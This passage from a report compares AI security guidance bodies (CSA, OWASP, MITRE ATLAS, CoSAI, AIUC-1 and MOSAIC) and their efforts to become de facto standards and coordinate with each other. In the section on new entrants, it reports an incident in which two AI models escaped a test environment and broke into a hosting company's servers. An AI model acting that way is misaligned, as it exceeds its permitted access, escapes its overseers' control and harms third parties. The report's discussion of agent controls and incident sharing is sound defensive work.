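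OWASP and MITRE are not among the five examples, yet CoSAI's Risk Map has mappings to their work and none to CSA's. One likely reason is that Google, a CoSAI sponsor, chose the mappings for its own framework before donating the data. The charter had already named Google's Secure AI Framework as something a member might contribute. Google's choice therefore seems to have influenced which outside frameworks CoSAI refers to more than the charter's list of partners did.

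The shared responsibility framework was the best opportunity for a joint CSA and CoSAI publication, but CoSAI published it alone and cited CSA's older model. Citing another organisation's work is much easier than writing a joint paper, which both organisations must agree on and approve.

### CSA's draft plan for working with the others

In March 2026, CSA drafted a plan for how it should deal with other bodies that write AI security guidance. The plan is on CSA's labs website, which holds drafts and AI-assisted notes that CSA hasn't officially reviewed, so it shows what someone at CSA had in mind but doesn't commit the organisation. The plan's rule is "reuse first, extend second, create last", meaning CSA should use another body's work where it can, add to it where it falls short, and write something new only when neither will do.

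Under the plan, CSA would propose six new ATLAS techniques to MITRE and write implementation guides for OWASP. It would contact MITRE in April and submit the techniques in June. The plan cites Zenity's contribution as a precedent. This division of labour is sensible because MITRE already has a process for outside proposals, and OWASP's short lists leave a lot of room for the detailed instructions that CSA is used to writing.

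The drafts are inconsistent about how far the work with MITRE had got. In a companion draft of the same date, also without official review, CSA's drafters wrote that they had analysed the gaps in ATLAS in close collaboration with MITRE's team. But the plan has the first outreach to MITRE in the following month. Informal conversations could have come before a formal approach, or the companion draft could have presented a hoped-for collaboration as fact. Without confirmation from MITRE, it is safer to rely on the plan.

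It is also unclear whether MITRE accepted any of the six techniques. CSA is not among the 16 organisations in Cunningham and Dotter's acknowledgements, but those cover work up to April, before the planned submission. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) data for July 2026 was last changed on 27 May, according to its header, which is also too early to show whether MITRE accepted them. A later release would be a better test. Judging by Zenity's case, accepted techniques would probably appear there as new techniques on the subjects CSA proposed, with CSA named in the release notes.

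On the OWASP side, the PyRIT study came out three months after the plan and follows the plan's rule closely, since it reuses an existing guide and an existing tool. But it continued a partnership with the AI Exchange that was already a year old, so little of it can be attributed to the plan. The GenAI Security Project has also kept producing practical guides under its own name. Its November 2026 releases included a second version of *Securing Agentic Applications*. A CSA implementation guide on that subject would probably cover much of the same ground.

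CSA's copyright terms make it harder for others to follow "reuse first". Under the red teaming guide's terms, readers may use it only for personal, non-commercial purposes and may not modify or redistribute it. Another body would need CSA's permission to adapt the guide, whereas anyone can adapt CoSAI's documents if they give credit.

The plan's biggest omission is that CSA's drafters planned no engagement with CoSAI. CoSAI's charter had named CSA as a partner almost two years earlier, and CoSAI's board was two months away from approving its shared responsibility framework. By March it was probably too late to write that framework together, but CSA could still have asked CoSAI to include a table matching the framework's parties to the AICM's five roles.

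## Competition to set the de facto standard, and the attempt to coordinate

Guidance becomes a de facto standard when buyers, auditors, tools or governments use it so widely that ignoring it puts an organization at a disadvantage, even if no standards body has voted on it. CSA, OWASP, MITRE and CoSAI each have a different way of getting their guidance adopted that widely.

### How each body's guidance could become the norm

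CSA relies on purchasing to make its AI-CAIQ questionnaire a de facto standard. A supplier that publishes its answers in CSA's Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR) registry can refer later customers to them, so the questionnaire saves suppliers more work as more buyers accept it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 with two levels:

- Level 1 is a self-assessment. The company answers the AI-CAIQ and publishes its answers.
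- Level 2 requires certification by an outside auditor, based on ISO/IEC 42001.

CSA also sells a check on Level 1 submissions called Valid-AI-ted, in which an AI system scores the answers and a passing company gets a badge. According to the CSAI Foundation, it costs $595, is free for CSA's corporate members, and allows up to ten attempts in a year with detailed feedback on each. A company can use the feedback to rewrite its answers and try again, so the badge is better evidence of complete answers than of working safeguards. For certificates, CSA charges a fee on top of the auditor's, which it uses to fund STAR. This gives CSA a direct financial interest in the AICM becoming the norm.

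OWASP reaches developers through the tools they already use. When it released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, OWASP (2025) reported that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to its guidance on agent threats or build it into their products. A developer who uses those products may follow OWASP's categories without reading an OWASP document. Security vendors also spread the lists, because a short list of well-known risks makes it easy to explain what a product protects against. OWASP helps these vendors with a directory of AI security products, which it expanded in September 2026.

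ATLAS spreads as analysts and tools use its technique numbers. If an analyst writes AML.T0086 in an incident report, other analysts know that the attacker used an agent's own tools to take data out, and they can search for similar cases. A detection tool can attach the same number to an alert. MITRE also runs a website where organisations can submit AI incidents. ATLAS can become the norm without winning over compliance departments, because OWASP and CoSAI already link their own work to it.

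CoSAI depends most on its sponsors. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon build its designs into their platforms, their customers get those designs by default, but sponsors don't have to implement the specifications they vote for. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed papers on signing models so that users can detect tampering, responding to AI incidents, managing agents' identities, and securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Zenity, which has joined CoSAI, backs OWASP and contributes to ATLAS, called OWASP and ATLAS "indispensable references" and presented CoSAI's specifications as the next step.

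### What the evidence of uptake shows

The four bodies publish no comparable figures on use. Registry entries, downloads, technique numbers in reports and sponsorships measure different things, so they can't be added up to rank the bodies.

CSA's best evidence is its registry, because every entry represents work by a named company. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2. The 3,400 assessments in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* come from the older cloud programme, so they show that CSA has many suppliers it could persuade to take an AI assessment, but not how many have taken one. A count of AI entries by level and year would be much more informative.

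OWASP's numbers are larger but are weaker evidence of adoption. Its 30,000 LinkedIn members needed only one click to join. OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM Top 10 in its first 48 hours, but some could have come from students, vendors or people who never read the file, and one person can download it several times. The count could also understate the list's reach, because a single copy can serve a whole company. Neither figure shows whether anyone changed an application because of the list.

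Evidence from governments and standards bodies is mixed. NIST hosts slides from an OWASP presentation on its agent work, but this is not an endorsement. OWASP's *AI Exchange* makes a stronger claim, crediting the project with shaping ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. This is OWASP's own account, but it is plausible because the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, co-edits the EU standard. Companies that follow those standards would be using some of OWASP's ideas, perhaps without knowing it. This may well prove to be OWASP's most important influence, and it comes from the AI Exchange rather than the better-known Top 10.

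Independent studies of coverage don't show which frameworks companies use. Open Security Architecture's comparison of the AICM with NIST's controls measured how far the two documents overlap, and a document can overlap with many others without anyone using it. A useful survey would record which framework companies consult when they buy AI, when they build it and when they report incidents, because many companies probably use a different one for each.

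### AIUC-1: a rival that CSA helped to write

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, competes with STAR for AI, but some of the same bodies have contributed to both. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures agents. AIUC-1 requires companies to have their certified agents red-teamed every quarter and their legal, operational and technical controls reviewed every year. AIUC has a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay when an agent it insures fails, but also a reason to be lenient, because the companies seeking certificates are its customers.

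The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists itself and MITRE among AIUC-1's technical contributors, along with Google Cloud, Cisco, Stanford and MIT. OWASP contributed from outside by publishing a crosswalk between the standard and its own Top 10 for agents on 25 May 2026 (OWASP, *AIUC-1*, 2026). The crosswalk lists eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, such as agent identity, containing an agent while it runs, and proving where its components came from. If AIUC makes those changes, OWASP's list will have shaped a certificate, even though OWASP doesn't issue one.

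On 30 June, CSA announced that companies in its registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. Ada, which sells customer service agents, has the mark on its entry, *Listings for Ada*.

CSA has good reasons to display a competitor's mark. AIUC-1 certifies a specific product, while ISO 42001 concerns how a company manages AI, so a careful buyer might want both. AIUC-1 also omits most of the AICM's ordinary company security controls. Because a company needs a STAR entry to show the mark in CSA's registry, AIUC-1's success could bring more companies to the registry. CSA and AIUC-1 compete mainly for buyers who will accept only one certificate and suppliers who will pay for only one.

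### New entrants in 2026

While these bodies were linking their work, a group led by Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard in May 2026, a set of rules for controlling agents while they run. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines "hooks", points where an agent's platform must pause and let a security policy decide what happens next. In the earlier example, a hook could hold the email agent's message until the recipient and contents had been checked. Zenity's group donated the standard to the GenAI Security Project, which announced it in September. OWASP had mostly described risks and fixes, so a technical standard for enforcement brings it closer to CoSAI's work on secure design.

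In June Microsoft published an Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials and much the same purpose. Its main component is a portable file that defines where, when and how an agent's platform checks policies. Both are meant to provide controls that work across agent frameworks, but if platforms split between them, developers will have to support both.

CSA also has new competition. On 17 June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications and testing criteria for auditing AI systems. Its backers include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. CSA has years of experience running a registry, but Appia's members are large enough to make its criteria matter if they use them in their own contracts.

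The biggest newcomer is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July to build open-source security tools for AI. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at the launch. A week later, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 members. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had not joined, although all three sponsor CoSAI. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Intel take part in both groups.

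Much of the Alliance's work consists of code, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, so it doesn't directly compete with lists of risks or controls. Its proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) overlaps more with existing work, because MITRE already collects AI incidents. Companies would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses to SAFE, and the Alliance would turn recurring failures into recommended safeguards. Investigators would also check whether a cloud or tool supplier had undermined the safeguards a company relied on. If companies report to only one of the two, each will know less about what attackers do and which safeguards fail.

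Some outside experts were sceptical. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, where Steve Wilson also works, told Muncaster that the major model developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security saw many such initiatives as attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate.

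NVIDIA's leadership was also a weakness because the Alliance wanted NVIDIA's rivals to join. On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes as a neutral home. The move should make it easier for competitors to take part, but it doesn't settle Kirkwood's question about liability.

### MOSAIC and the case for coordination

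By the time most of these projects appeared, the older bodies had agreed that they needed to coordinate. On 21 April 2026, the OWASP AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, held an invitation-only forum in Arlington, near Washington. The participants formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination).

MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding initiatives: CSA, CoSAI, NIST, the OWASP AI Exchange, the OWASP GenAI Security Project, SANS, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. MITRE is not among them, and it was also missing in May from the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). It is unclear whether MITRE has joined since. Its absence is a significant gap because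 ATLAS is a common reference point.

The public case for MOSAIC is that conflicting guidance wastes defenders' time. In the announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (SANS Institute, 2026), Rob T. Lee of SANS said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. This fits the documents, since CSA and CoSAI, for example, wrote separate schemes for dividing responsibility. The statistics in the announcement are weaker support. SANS found that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% report breaches linked to those gaps. But a skills shortage is a different problem from conflicting guidance and would remain even if every framework agreed.

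The founders planned to agree on definitions of basic terms, including "safety", "security" and "risk". "Safety" may be the hardest to agree on, because CSA has mostly used the word narrowly.

They also agreed that every member would stay fully independent. This probably made it easier for competing bodies to join, but it means MOSAIC can't stop a member from publishing a document that duplicates another's. The members also describe MOSAIC's purpose somewhat differently. Van der Veer said its job was to connect existing frameworks rather than build a new one, while the Center for Internet Security said it would publish best practices, which could easily become one more document to follow.

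The most concrete contribution at the launch was a shared taxonomy from the AI Exchange, built on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links security standards. OpenCRE is a hub in which each topic has one common entry, and each framework links its own requirements to that entry. Linking eight frameworks directly to each other would take 28 crosswalks, but linking them through a hub takes eight. When OWASP renumbers its list, only its links to the hub need correcting, not every other body's references to OWASP. Like a crosswalk, though, a hub doesn't make the linked requirements equivalent.

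### Who should host it

MOSAIC's founders chose GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, as their common workspace, so someone had to own the repository. On 7 May, van der Veer (2026), in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, asked OWASP's global board to speed up approval of a repository under OWASP's name. More than two weeks had passed since the forum, and he wanted OWASP to use what he called its "window of opportunity" before another member set up an alternative.

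This sounds more competitive than the public announcements, but van der Veer had good reasons. The AI Exchange had organised the forum, and he argued that OWASP had a good reputation in AI security and trusted, open governance. A second repository would also have split the discussion, which would have made little sense for a project meant to reduce duplication. OWASP's role was already public, because SANS Institute had announced that the workspace would follow OWASP's governance principles.

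Even so, hosting has advantages for OWASP. People who come to MOSAIC for a map of the field will find it under OWASP's name, and OWASP controls the account where the members work. Steve Springett replied that OWASP was well placed to have a "leadership stake" in the effort and that its staff were handling the setup. Van der Veer's expectations were fairly modest. He wrote that MOSAIC would at worst be a standardised map of a few initiatives with some agreement on terms, and at best a busy platform through which many organisations could speak with "one voice".

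### What MOSAIC has delivered

OWASP did get the MOSAIC repository, which had no published releases as of June 2026. By then MOSAIC had a website, a discussion space and a roadmap, and people could try the OpenCRE taxonomy in beta. The shared definitions were still in progress, as was an "initiative card", a standard form on which each body would describe its work.

The first formal milestone in MOSAIC's *Roadmap* was a charter, due on 1 August, which the member organisations would approve. Until then, MOSAIC depended on personal commitments by the people involved, who could change jobs and might be unable to delay a colleague's publication. It is unclear whether the members finished the charter on time.

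CoSAI took a more practical step. By its second anniversary in July, it had added CSA, OWASP and the AI Alliance to its Technical Steering Committee. CSA can now point out an overlap before CoSAI finishes a document. If it had been able to do so a year earlier, that might have prevented the two separate schemes for dividing responsibility. But the governing board still has the final vote, and CSA's seat on the committee doesn't give CoSAI any say over what CSA publishes.

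Agent identity will be an early test of both arrangements. MOSAIC chose it as the first topic to coordinate, with NIST leading the discussion. Several bodies are working on how to prove which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. CoSAI is developing an Open Delegation and Identity Standard, which extends existing login and identity protocols to agents. OWASP has included identity among the gaps in AIUC-1, and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have contributed identity tools. CoSAI's standard could become the shared standard if the others adopt it or help write it. If CSA or OWASP publishes a separate one, companies will again have to work out how the two fit together.
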